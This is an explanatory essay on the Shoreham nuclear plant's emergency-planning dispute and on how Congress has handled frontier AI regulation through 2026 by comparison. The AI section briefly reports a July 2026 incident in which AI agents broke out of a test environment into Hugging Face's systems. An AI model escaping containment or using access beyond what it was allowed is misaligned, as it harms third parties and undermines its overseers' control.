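The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished a reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, but unlike most utilities with finished plants it never ran it commercially. It had already agreed to close the plant when the NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989. Like other utilities, LILCO was hurt by slow growth in demand and high interest rates. Its opponents could also use a requirement introduced after the Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC be satisfied somebody could protect the people living around a reactor before letting it run.

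### Evacuation plans become a licence condition

Before the Three Mile Island accident, state and local governments prepared plans for a reactor accident "on a voluntary basis, if at all", as NRC staff later wrote. A state could ask the NRC to concur in its plan, but the concurrence applied to the whole state, not to a particular plant, and no licence depended on it. Regulators assumed that good equipment and sound management made an evacuation unlikely. Three federal agencies had shared most civil emergency planning since 1973, according to LegiStorm's *Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Facilities* (1979), a summary of a GAO report. In 1979 Carter merged them into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which in December took the lead in emergency planning for the areas outside nuclear plants.

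In section 109 of the 1980 authorization act, Congress made emergency planning a licence condition and gave the NRC two ways to approve a new reactor. The NRC could find, after consulting FEMA, that a state or local plan covered accidents at the plant and met the NRC's guidelines. If no such plan existed, it could rely on "a State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance that running the plant would not endanger public health and safety.

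Only the second option mentioned the utility, and Congress did not require the NRC to consult FEMA about that option. The conferees said they did not want to penalise a company because a state or county had submitted no plan or a poor one. Shapar told colleagues that both chambers had debated the point extensively, and that nothing in the act required the NRC to refuse a licence automatically when state and local plans fell short. But the conferees also wanted every plant to have a state plan eventually, and Congress paid for eight more NRC staff to help state and local governments prepare. The conferees seem to have been thinking of slow or careless governments, since they did not discuss what should happen if one refused to plan because it wanted to stop the plant.

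The NRC issued detailed rules seven weeks after Carter signed the act. Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent the text to a board considering licences for another plant. The rules required two emergency planning zones around each large power reactor. Within about 10 miles, officials had to be ready to shelter or evacuate people before a cloud of radioactive material reached them, and within about 50 miles, to protect food and water. Officials could adjust the boundaries to suit roads, terrain and local jurisdictions.

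The rules set sixteen standards for these plans, on matters such as staffing, communications, medical care and training. The authorities had to be able to alert everyone in the inner zone within about 15 minutes of a company warning them of an accident. The NRC admitted that the technical basis for this figure was open to dispute. Each plant had to hold an exercise every year, and federal agencies would join one at each site every five years. FEMA assessed the state and local plans, while the NRC assessed the company's plan and then judged them all together. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding stood unless someone rebutted it.

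The NRC would grant a licence only if it had reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency. A company could try to show that its plan would work if people followed it, but it was much harder to show that they would follow it if the local police had refused to take part. The rules did not mention plans written by a utility alone, but they let a company argue that the faults in a plan were not significant, that other measures made up for them, or that there were compelling reasons to run the plant anyway.

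A county had far more power over an unfinished reactor than over one that already had its licence. If the NRC found serious faults in the emergency planning around a licensed plant, the owner had four months to correct them, and the NRC would then decide whether to close the plant or do something less drastic.

Some commenters on the draft warned the NRC that it was giving states and counties a veto. The NRC replied that these governments could already block a reactor through zoning and control of electricity prices, so the effect was not significantly different. It conceded that zoning decisions generally came once, when a company chose its site, whereas governments would have to renew their commitment to emergency planning periodically. It expected state and local officials to act as "partners".

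### Shoreham and Suffolk County

LILCO announced the Shoreham plant in April 1965. Brookhaven National Laboratory already ran research reactors a few miles away, and the plan met little formal opposition at first. In 1969 LILCO proposed another reactor at Lloyd Harbor, in a more crowded area closer to New York City. Residents defeated that plan within a year and then turned to Shoreham.

The plant's cost grew enormously, as the table shows. The 1984 figure comes from the introduction to Lanouette's *Wilson Quarterly* article, which treats merely completing the plant as a success by the standards of the time.

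| Date | Cost or estimate | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65 million to $75 million | Announcement of a 540-megawatt plant, due in 1973 |
| Late 1970s | Nearly $2 billion | Construction of a larger, 820-megawatt plant |
| 1984 | $4.2 billion | Completion |
| 1989 | About $6 billion | Agreement to close the plant |

Shoreham's cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about $140 to more than $7,000, while prices in general roughly quadrupled. Low productivity at the site and design changes ordered by the NRC caused part of the increase. After 1984 LILCO was paying interest and upkeep on a finished plant that earned nothing, which probably explains most of the last increase.

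Suffolk County, where the plant stood, had at first cooperated. LILCO discussed its outline emergency plan with state and local authorities before it received its construction permit. The plant's supporters later sued the county in federal court, alleging that it had helped LILCO with a fuller plan from early 1975 until early 1982 (the judge's opinion is on vLex).

Public opinion had meanwhile turned against the plant. In June 1979, about two months after the Three Mile Island accident, 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham and police arrested 600. In polls by the newspaper Newsday, 43 per cent of Long Islanders opposed the plant in 1981 and 74 per cent in 1986.

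On 17 February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature resolved, by 15 votes to 1, that people could not be evacuated safely after a serious accident. The county then asked the NRC to end the licensing case, saying that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". Mario Cuomo, who had become governor of New York the month before, ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored.

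The county's argument depended on the shape of Long Island. Its road bridges and tunnels are all at the western end, so anyone driving from Shoreham to the mainland would have to travel about 60 miles towards New York City. However, the NRC's rules required evacuation only from the 10-mile zone. The NRC noted that this zone lay entirely within Suffolk County or Long Island Sound, so no neighbouring county could organise the evacuation instead.

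The county answered that far more people would leave than officials told to go, and that they would block the roads for those closest to the plant. The exodus from around Three Mile Island was good evidence for this. It is less clear that no plan could have helped. The county had reportedly been working on a plan until the year before, and its legislators knew that declaring evacuation impossible might stop an unpopular plant.

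### A plan without a government

LILCO responded with its Transition Plan, in which its own employees would do work that normally belongs to the police and other public officials, such as directing traffic. The county and the state said that state and local law barred a private company from performing ten of the plan's tasks. LILCO (1984) defended itself with five legal arguments. The state and the county also sued in the New York courts in March 1984, and the town of Southampton followed in May. Lanpher, a lawyer for the county, informed the NRC in February 1985 that a state judge had ruled against LILCO under New York's constitution and laws. The ruling stood for three years, until New York's highest court dismissed the suits as premature in 1988.

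One of LILCO's arguments, which it called "realism", was that state and county officials would help in a real accident, whatever they said beforehand. Suffolk County and New York State asked the licensing board to reject this argument without considering it. The NRC's commissioners accepted it in 1986, writing that they could not take the officials' denials "at face value".

Meanwhile, FEMA had arranged to test the plan in an exercise on 13 February 1986. In the memorandum *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986), John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice of the United States, briefed the White House counsel on the county's refusal to take part. According to documents at the Reagan Library, the county made it a crime to play the part of a state or county official in such a test. In *Resolution No. 1255-1985* (1985), Suffolk County justified the ban by saying it had a duty to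 stop others from usurping its police powers. The NRC and FEMA promised that federal employees would only act the roles and would not exercise any powers.

LILCO and the federal government sued, and three days before the exercise a federal judge stopped Suffolk County from enforcing its law, which made holding the exercise a crime (*Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk*, U.S. District Court, 1986). But in March 1987 a federal appeals court decided that the county was entitled to refuse to plan. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987), the refusal did not conflict with federal law because LILCO could still apply for its licence. The county therefore did not have to take part in rehearsals.

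The exercise went ahead but did not settle whether the plan was adequate. FEMA's regional director resigned in April 1986 in a dispute with superiors over a statement that the exercise could not give reasonable assurance of public safety without state and county participation. An NRC licensing board later found that the exercise had covered too little of the plan and had revealed fundamental flaws in it. For example, LILCO's employees had been slow to pass on information about simulated road accidents. FEMA gave a favourable verdict only after a second exercise in June 1988.

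LILCO had more success with its low-power tests. Under a change that the NRC proposed in 1981 and adopted the next year, a company could run a reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power without a finding on emergency plans outside the plant. LILCO began its tests, which made the reactor radioactive, in 1985. The state and county challenged them in court. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987) reports that the judges held the case was moot because LILCO had finished the tests.

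### The realism rule

In March 1987 the NRC proposed a rule for judging a utility's emergency plan when state or local governments would not cooperate. The agency received about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters and petitions with 16,300 signatures. On 5 August the House voted 261 to 160 against blocking the rule at Shoreham and at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The final rule took effect in December 1987 (NRC, 1988).

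Under the rule, the NRC judged a utility's plan by the same sixteen standards as a government's plan, but made allowances where the utility could not meet them without official help. It assumed that state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency and would generally follow the utility's plan. Opponents could try to rebut the second assumption, for example by offering an adequate plan of their own that officials would actually use. But a county that did this would have given the NRC the plan it needed to issue the licence.

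The NRC still required reasonable assurance that people would be adequately protected, and expected this to be harder to show without state and county participation. Suffolk County argued that people could not get away in time, but the NRC set no maximum evacuation time and no limit on the dose people might receive. It looked for "reasonable and feasible dose reduction under the circumstances", so a plan could pass even if the evacuation was slow. In written answers to questions, the NRC agreed that an unusually difficult site was relevant.

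FEMA was uncomfortable with the approach because it would have to guess how absent officials might behave. The NRC replied that FEMA could point out which of its judgements were guesses. Their staffs then worked out the details together, and Podolak, Sanders and colleagues (1988) published guidance on such plans that September.

Opponents suspected that the NRC had written the rule to rescue the two plants, since no other pending case raised the issue. Robert Mrazek, a Democratic congressman from Long Island, asked for a record of the agency's contacts with utilities and other federal agencies about the rule. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, refused, calling the request "wholly inappropriate" for this kind of rulemaking. The NRC said it was carrying out what Congress had decided in 1980. Congress had repeated the main provisions of section 109 in two later authorization acts but had let the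 section lapse by then, so the NRC had to rely on its general powers.

Massachusetts, New York, Suffolk County and others challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, which upheld it in September 1988. Turk (1988), an NRC lawyer, sent the judgment to the board handling the Seabrook case. The appeals court found it reasonable to expect officials to follow the only plan available, especially since state and local governments said they preferred a planned response to an improvised one.

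The prediction is plausible as far as officials' intentions go, since a police chief is unlikely to ignore a radiation leak on principle. But officers who had never studied the plan or practised their part in it might do their best and still respond badly. The Union of Concerned Scientists made a related objection, that the rule assumed local governments would have the resources to carry out the plan. The court did not rule on this objection, which it considered part of a different dispute.

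### The federal government offers to take charge

On 18 November 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12657, which directed FEMA to help any utility whose state or local government would not plan adequately for emergencies (White House, 1988). Ten days earlier, George Bush had won the presidential election against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts and the leading official opponent of the Seabrook plant. FEMA had to consult the state's governor and use the utility's resources as far as possible before turning to federal ones. It would then evaluate the plan as if a state or local government had written it. FEMA also had to seek repayment from the utility and, where the law allowed, from the governments that had refused to take part.

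The boldest provision let FEMA take command in a real accident if no competent state or local authority was available. Edward Markey, who had led the House campaign for a moratorium and had joined the lawsuit against the realism rule, asked whether any law allowed this. In response, the Congressional Research Service's *Whether the Federal Emergency Management Agency May Assume "Command and Control Functions"* (1989) interpreted command as police powers, such as ordering people to leave and directing traffic, and concluded that neither of the two most likely statutes gave FEMA those powers.

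One of these statutes was the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which Congress passed to prepare for a nuclear attack. During the debate, McMahon, the sponsor of the 1946 Act, pointed out that it provided no federal units to move into badly damaged areas. In 1985, FEMA's acting general counsel concluded that the act gave the agency no such authority. The second statute, on disaster relief, applied only if a governor asked for help. FEMA could probably run exercises under the 1950 law, but in an emergency its staff would have needed the cooperation of the same officials whose absence had led to the order.

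The order remained in place after the dispute ended. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations, current to August 2026, still refers to an agreement that the NRC and FEMA made in 1991 to support the order.

### The settlement

By 1988 LILCO was winning many of its federal cases, but it still depended on the state for its income. In 1985 New York's utility regulators had ruled that LILCO had spent about $1.4 billion on Shoreham imprudently and could not recover it from customers. The company lost much of its remaining public support that year, when it took nearly two weeks to restore everyone's electricity after Hurricane Gloria. In 1986 the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which could take over LILCO but was not allowed to run a nuclear plant.

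In September 1988 a licensing board dismissed the state and county from the case for withholding documents. On 28 February 1989 Cuomo and LILCO announced that the state would take over the plant and close it. With the plant's main opponents out of the case, the NRC granted the full-power licence in April 1989, although LILCO had already agreed not to use it.

Most of the $6 billion cost fell on LILCO's customers. The surcharge reported in accounts of the deal, 3 per cent on electricity bills for thirty years, could have covered only a small part of it. A household paying $1,000 a year would have contributed $900, while the plant had cost about $6,000 for each of LILCO's roughly one million customers. Higher rates had to cover much more, and shareholders lost the money that regulators had disallowed. The surcharge applied across Long Island, so those paying it included many people who had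 never voted in Suffolk County.

LIPA bought the plant for one dollar in 1992 and finished dismantling the reactor in 1994, at a cost of $186 million. LILCO had run it for the equivalent of only about two days at full power, so the fuel was nearly new, but the company still had to pay Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, $50 million to take it. According to the NRC's official history, the agency's new decommissioning rules had not settled how to pay for dismantling reactors that closed early, as Shoreham and two others had. Utilities expected to save for the work over a reactor's whole life, and these reactors had not run long enough to cover the cost.

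### Why Seabrook opened

The 10-mile zone around Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, included six towns in Massachusetts. In 1986, after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, Dukakis announced that Massachusetts would not take part in planning for those towns. As on Long Island, the company wrote its own plan for the area where governments would not help. Seabrook's low-power tests also raised the question of whether a prompt public warning system had to be in place first. The NRC proposed not to require one and received nearly 1,700 comments, most from private citizens and most from New England.

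FEMA doubted in 1987 that the authorities could protect summer crowds on the beaches near the Seabrook plant, but changed its position the following year. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in January 1988. But the NRC granted a full-power licence in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation that August.

The most important difference between Seabrook and Shoreham was that New Hampshire's government supported Seabrook and prepared an emergency plan for its own side of the border, so the NRC had to rely on the realism rule for only part of the zone. Massachusetts did not set the electricity prices of Seabrook's main owner and had no way to take over the plant. New York could set LILCO's prices and take over Shoreham, and it had no reason to help the company complete the emergency planning that the county had stopped.

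### Whose decision it was

Supporters of nuclear power described Suffolk County's refusal as a local veto that Congress never intended. The text of section 109 and the conferees' explanation largely support this view, since Congress expected the NRC to consider a utility's plan when governments had produced nothing suitable. The refusal did not legally prevent the NRC from licensing the plant, but it caused delay, which was very expensive for a company that had borrowed billions of dollars. The delay also had other causes. A crankshaft broke in one of Shoreham's emergency diesel generators in August 1983, so LILCO had major repairs to make whatever the county did.

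As the Constitution has since been understood, Congress could not have ended the dispute by ordering the county to write a plan. In 1992, in a case New York brought over radioactive waste, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot compel states to carry out a federal regulatory programme.

The plant's opponents held that the people who would have had to flee were entitled to a say. Their argument is strong, because the 1954 licensing system had given those people very little. The county's near-unanimous vote and the polls suggest that it represented them fairly well, although the school district that depended on the plant's taxes took LILCO's side in court. The county's timing is harder to defend. LILCO had almost finished building the plant when Suffolk decided that the area could not be evacuated, and the county's residents then paid for a plant that produced almost no electricity. Gwyneth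 Cravens, a journalist who supports nuclear power, estimates that running Shoreham would have avoided about three million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

Joan Aron's *Licensed to Kill?* (1998), the first detailed case study of the dispute, puts more weight on the public's loss of trust in the NRC and the nuclear industry. It also criticises LILCO's managers for disregarding what the public wanted and for continuing with the plant after the economics of nuclear power had changed. This account explains why a county that had cooperated for years turned against the plant, and why federal assurances made so little difference, better than the evacuation rule does. It does not explain why Shoreham closed and Seabrook opened, since Seabrook's opponents were at least as determined. Police arrested more than 1,400 of them at the construction site in 1977, but New Hampshire's government still wanted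 the plant.

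## Congress and AI, 2025 to December 2026, compared with 1945 and 1979

The federal government wrote the rules on reactor safety, although New York State helped to close a finished reactor at Shoreham. With AI, several states have written safety rules before Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California, New York and Illinois now have laws for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Congress had passed no such law by 5 December 2026.

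### Where federal law stands

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the innovation and security of advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the order's system for checking new models before release as voluntary. A later president could revoke the order. Companies also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, test their models, but it cannot stop a release. In late June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

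Earlier that month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much larger proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act. They published it as a discussion draft so that companies, researchers and the public could comment before they introduced a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

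On 23 July they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Any company that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to publish information about the model, and larger developers would also need yearly independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days, and then for 90 days at a time, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

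Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent agency like the NRC.

| Measure | Main effect | Position on 5 December 2026 |
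|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary checks before release | In force |
| Great American AI Act | National rules for AI, with a three-year block on state laws about its development | Discussion draft; the sponsors moved its core into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Transparency, audits, incident reports and an emergency power to suspend models | A House bill, not law |
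| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | A Senate bill, not law |
| Lieu-Moran bill | A "kill switch" in powerful models; Homeland Security could order shutdowns | A House bill, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, new department | Sponsors introduced it in September; not law |
| Khanna's proposal | Independent agency like the NRC | Congress has created no such agency |

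The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Bills before the shock

In 1945 the War Department had a complete bill ready within weeks of Hiroshima. In 1979 Congress was already working on the NRC's budget bill and added safety provisions to it. In 2026 legislators had far more bills to choose from. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Committees had approved eleven over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor. In mid-September the House did pass a bill about who should pay for data centres' electricity.

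Ready proposals therefore did not lead to a quick law. The president and the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, at least at first, and Congress had to pass the NRC bill in some form to keep the agency running. By contrast, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) concluded in September that no AI bill had a critical mass of support.

Working in public has helped the drafters, though. Critics pointed out that the Great American AI Act based its duties on revenue, so a rich laboratory with nothing yet to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. The sponsors closed this gap in the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Royall and Marbury's draft was secret, so they had no such chance to find its faults. But Obernolte and Trahan also left the Great American AI Act's whistleblower protections out of the new bill, and seven weeks later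 a former employee of an AI company set off the most intense debate Congress had held on the subject.

The delay since the warnings of September 2026 is not long compared with the two nuclear cases. McMahon introduced his bill more than four months after Hiroshima, and Carter signed the NRC's authorization act fifteen months after the Three Mile Island accident. But when the 2026 warnings came, the House had only about a week of meetings left before the midterm elections, whereas the Congress of 1945 had more than a year left in its term.

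### Existing law and the missing regulator

Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that Congress does not need a founding law for AI. In this view, Congress rarely writes new law for a new technology and usually does not have to. Nuclear weapons were the exception, because no existing statute was relevant to them. Kreps calls AI "new wine that can fit in older bottles", meaning that existing law can cover it. Courts can apply the Copyright Act of 1976, for instance, to decide whether a company may train a model on other people's writing. Journalists, investors, users and developers also restrain a technology without any new statute.

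Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, have made a political version of this argument. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and Johnson said guardrails already existed.

Kreps's argument works best where AI causes a familiar kind of harm, such as fraud or copying. It is weaker for the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, so it is much harder to apply when nobody at the developer intended the break-in. Hugging Face could still sue for its losses, but only afterwards, and no federal statute required OpenAI to contain the agents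 to a particular security standard. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add such a requirement after the incident.

Kreps also doubted that regulators could find a clear threshold for dangerous AI, since nobody can say exactly when a machine becomes intelligent. The FRONTIER Act avoids that question by counting the computing operations used in training. The count is easy to state in a law, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

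In this respect AI falls between the two nuclear cases. Congress had no atomic regulator in 1945, but in 1979 it had the NRC, which could close any reactor in the country. CAISI can study a model but cannot forbid its release. The state laws are binding, and replacing them is the most contentious part of the FRONTIER Act. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding them with a weak federal standard. Khan argues that Congress could cancel the state rules in a sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them, and there might be no working rules in between. The NRC avoided such a gap in 1975 because it began with the AEC's staff and licensing rules.

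The bills also revive the argument about who should be in charge. Trahan said that the FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", and keep it out of the national security agencies. McMahon's supporters made a similar argument for a civilian commission. But the AEC had five Senate-confirmed members, the government's plants and a large budget. The FRONTIER Act would give the daily work to a new under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce without a Senate vote, and it provides no money for the job.

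Khanna's model is closer to the AEC and the NRC, but Congress could no longer fully copy their independence. Congress had protected the commissioners of both agencies from dismissal without cause, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended such protections for agency officials. Congress could still require several commissioners, fixed terms and Senate confirmation, but a president could remove commissioners for decisions the president disliked.

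### Committees

In 1945, senators argued about jurisdiction before they argued about the bill, and they created a special committee where McMahon could write a better one. Nobody had that role in 1979, and Congress's handling of AI now looks more like 1979. The Commerce committees have the strongest claim to jurisdiction over AI, but the leading bills would give work to the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and each choice of department favours different legislators.

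Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed one in September to coordinate policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) urged the candidates for Senate majority leader to consider the same idea and complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan for a joint committee of the House and Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

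These proposals sound like McMahon's special committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but they are probably much weaker. Hickenlooper wants a committee that would "complement" the existing ones, and Van Hollen wants the existing ones to keep overseeing the industry. The Joint Committee's power came from its exclusive control over atomic bills and secrets. A panel that can only hold hearings would educate its members and attract attention, but it could not decide which bill goes to a vote.

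The existing committees have reason to prefer the weaker kind of committee. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found wide support in the House for a select committee, along with private complaints that it would clash with existing ones. One senior Democrat on a committee liked the idea because the panel's staff could learn about AI "for me".

### Parties and the president

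The McMahon bill had sponsors in both parties, and the sharpest fight over new reactors in 1979 was between two Democrats, Markey and Udall. The parties are increasingly, but not completely, divided over AI. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members of both parties disagreed widely among themselves. The main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act come from both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their testing bill.

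The leaders are further apart. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for slower development. Johnson rejected any moratorium, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) describes a middle position taken by John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate. Thune thought guardrails for frontier models made sense, asked for a "light touch", and was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill to make developers guard against catastrophic risks.

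The clearest difference from both nuclear episodes is the president's position. Truman and Carter both wanted stronger nuclear controls and signed the laws that Congress passed. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September and said that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports.

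Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next Congress will probably want a stronger law than the president does. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto should lead legislators to a light-touch bill. The expected Senate numbers support the point about the veto, though not the case for a light touch. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 seats. They would need 60 votes to end a filibuster, the usual way for a minority to block a bill, and 67 to override a veto. The House passed the main nuclear bills of 1946 and 1980 by more than two-thirds, although neither president threatened a veto.

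The bill need not be weak. Hawley, a Republican, is the chief sponsor of a testing programme stricter than anything in federal law. The greater risk for supporters of regulation is that AI becomes a partisan issue. Hickenlooper wants a select committee partly to present Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That may help Democrats win elections, but it gives Republicans less reason to supply the votes the bill still needs.

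### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Chief executives also gave warnings, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the growing urgency of those warnings with the resistance they met in Washington.

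Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. House leaders kept to their plan for a short September sitting and a six-week recess. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027.

These warnings resemble the atomic scientists' campaign of 1945, because in both cases people who had built a technology bypassed those in charge of it. But the scientists had an easier task, since they began by trying to stop the May-Johnson bill, and stopping a bill in Congress is much simpler than passing one. The AI researchers need majorities in both chambers and a president's signature, and they have not united behind one proposal.

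The scientists could also point to Hiroshima as proof that the bomb worked, whereas Coxon was asking legislators to believe a forecast. A senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The July break-in was better evidence for Congress because it had already happened, but it was far less serious than human extinction.

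After the first alarm, the atomic scientists organised and kept up the pressure for months. Three months is too short to know whether the AI researchers will do the same. They may find it harder, because many of them still work for the companies they want Congress to restrain.

Their employers' position is also different. The War Department wrote the bill that the younger scientists opposed. AI executives have asked for regulation, which led Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, to call the problem "so straightforward". It is less straightforward than that because the companies want different rules. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI should have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under this proposal, Khan explains, CAISI could not block a model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able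 to block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

Johnson told the executives that if they wanted to slow down, they should. This is a fair challenge to any one of them, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, which is a good reason to ask for a law that binds them all. Johnson makes the same argument about countries when he says that China is the reason the United States cannot pause.

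### Who holds the technology

In 1945 the government controlled all of the atomic technology, so Congress could decide which officials should run the programme without taking anything from a private owner. It could also summon Groves and ask him how the plants worked. Today private companies own the models, employ most of the experts and pay for the data centres, and even proposals to control chips or protect secrets have to take this into account.

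Congress's position on AI is closer to its position in 1979, when utilities owned the reactors and Congress regulated them from outside. But the government had invented the reactor and licensed every one the utilities ran, so the NRC's staff understood the machines at least as well as most utilities did. Speaking about AI in September, Johnson told reporters that Congress was "not the expert on this subject because we are not in the frontier labs". In 1945 the War Department, which held the technology, wrote the first bill, and legislators took months to learn enough to write their own. Khan sees a similar danger in 2026 and argues that if policymakers simply ratify the companies' proposals, the process will be democratic in name only.

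Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who is retiring from the Senate, suggested that the AI industry start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and that Congress could then put some of the results into law. The original Manhattan Project belonged to the government, yet Congress still spent most of a year removing it from the control of the people who had run it.

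## Whether the 1946 Act's controls could work on AI

Other American officials had compared AI to the Manhattan Project before Tillis did. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both as examples of a comparison that she thinks is misdirecting policy. When Congress took over from the original project in 1946, it relied on control of materials, ownership, secrecy, patent rules and a civilian commission, each of which depended on particular facts about atomic energy.

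### Chips and fissionable material

Nobody could make a bomb without fissionable material, and in 1946 only a few enormous government plants produced it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. It argues that the amount of computing largely determines what a model can do, and that officials can control chips more easily than algorithms or data because chips are physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that chips and nuclear material are both expensive, countable and made by few suppliers. But chips don't emit radiation that a detector at a border could pick up.

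The US government already controls access to AI chips. It has restricted their sale to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, while leading developers use many thousands. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on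 shipping chips. The 1946 Act needed no such provision because uranium could not be used remotely.

The rule may well slow Chinese developers, but they can still rent computing power below the threshold and use chips made in China.

A limit on computing also weakens over time in a way that a limit on uranium does not. Better designs have reduced the material a bomb needs, but physics sets a minimum. The cost of a given AI ability, by contrast, keeps falling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study, cites research suggesting that better chips and algorithms could eventually let people develop AI without huge data centres. If the cost fell tenfold a year, work that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years. As algorithms improve, models below a fixed limit, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations, will eventually do what only larger ones can do now.

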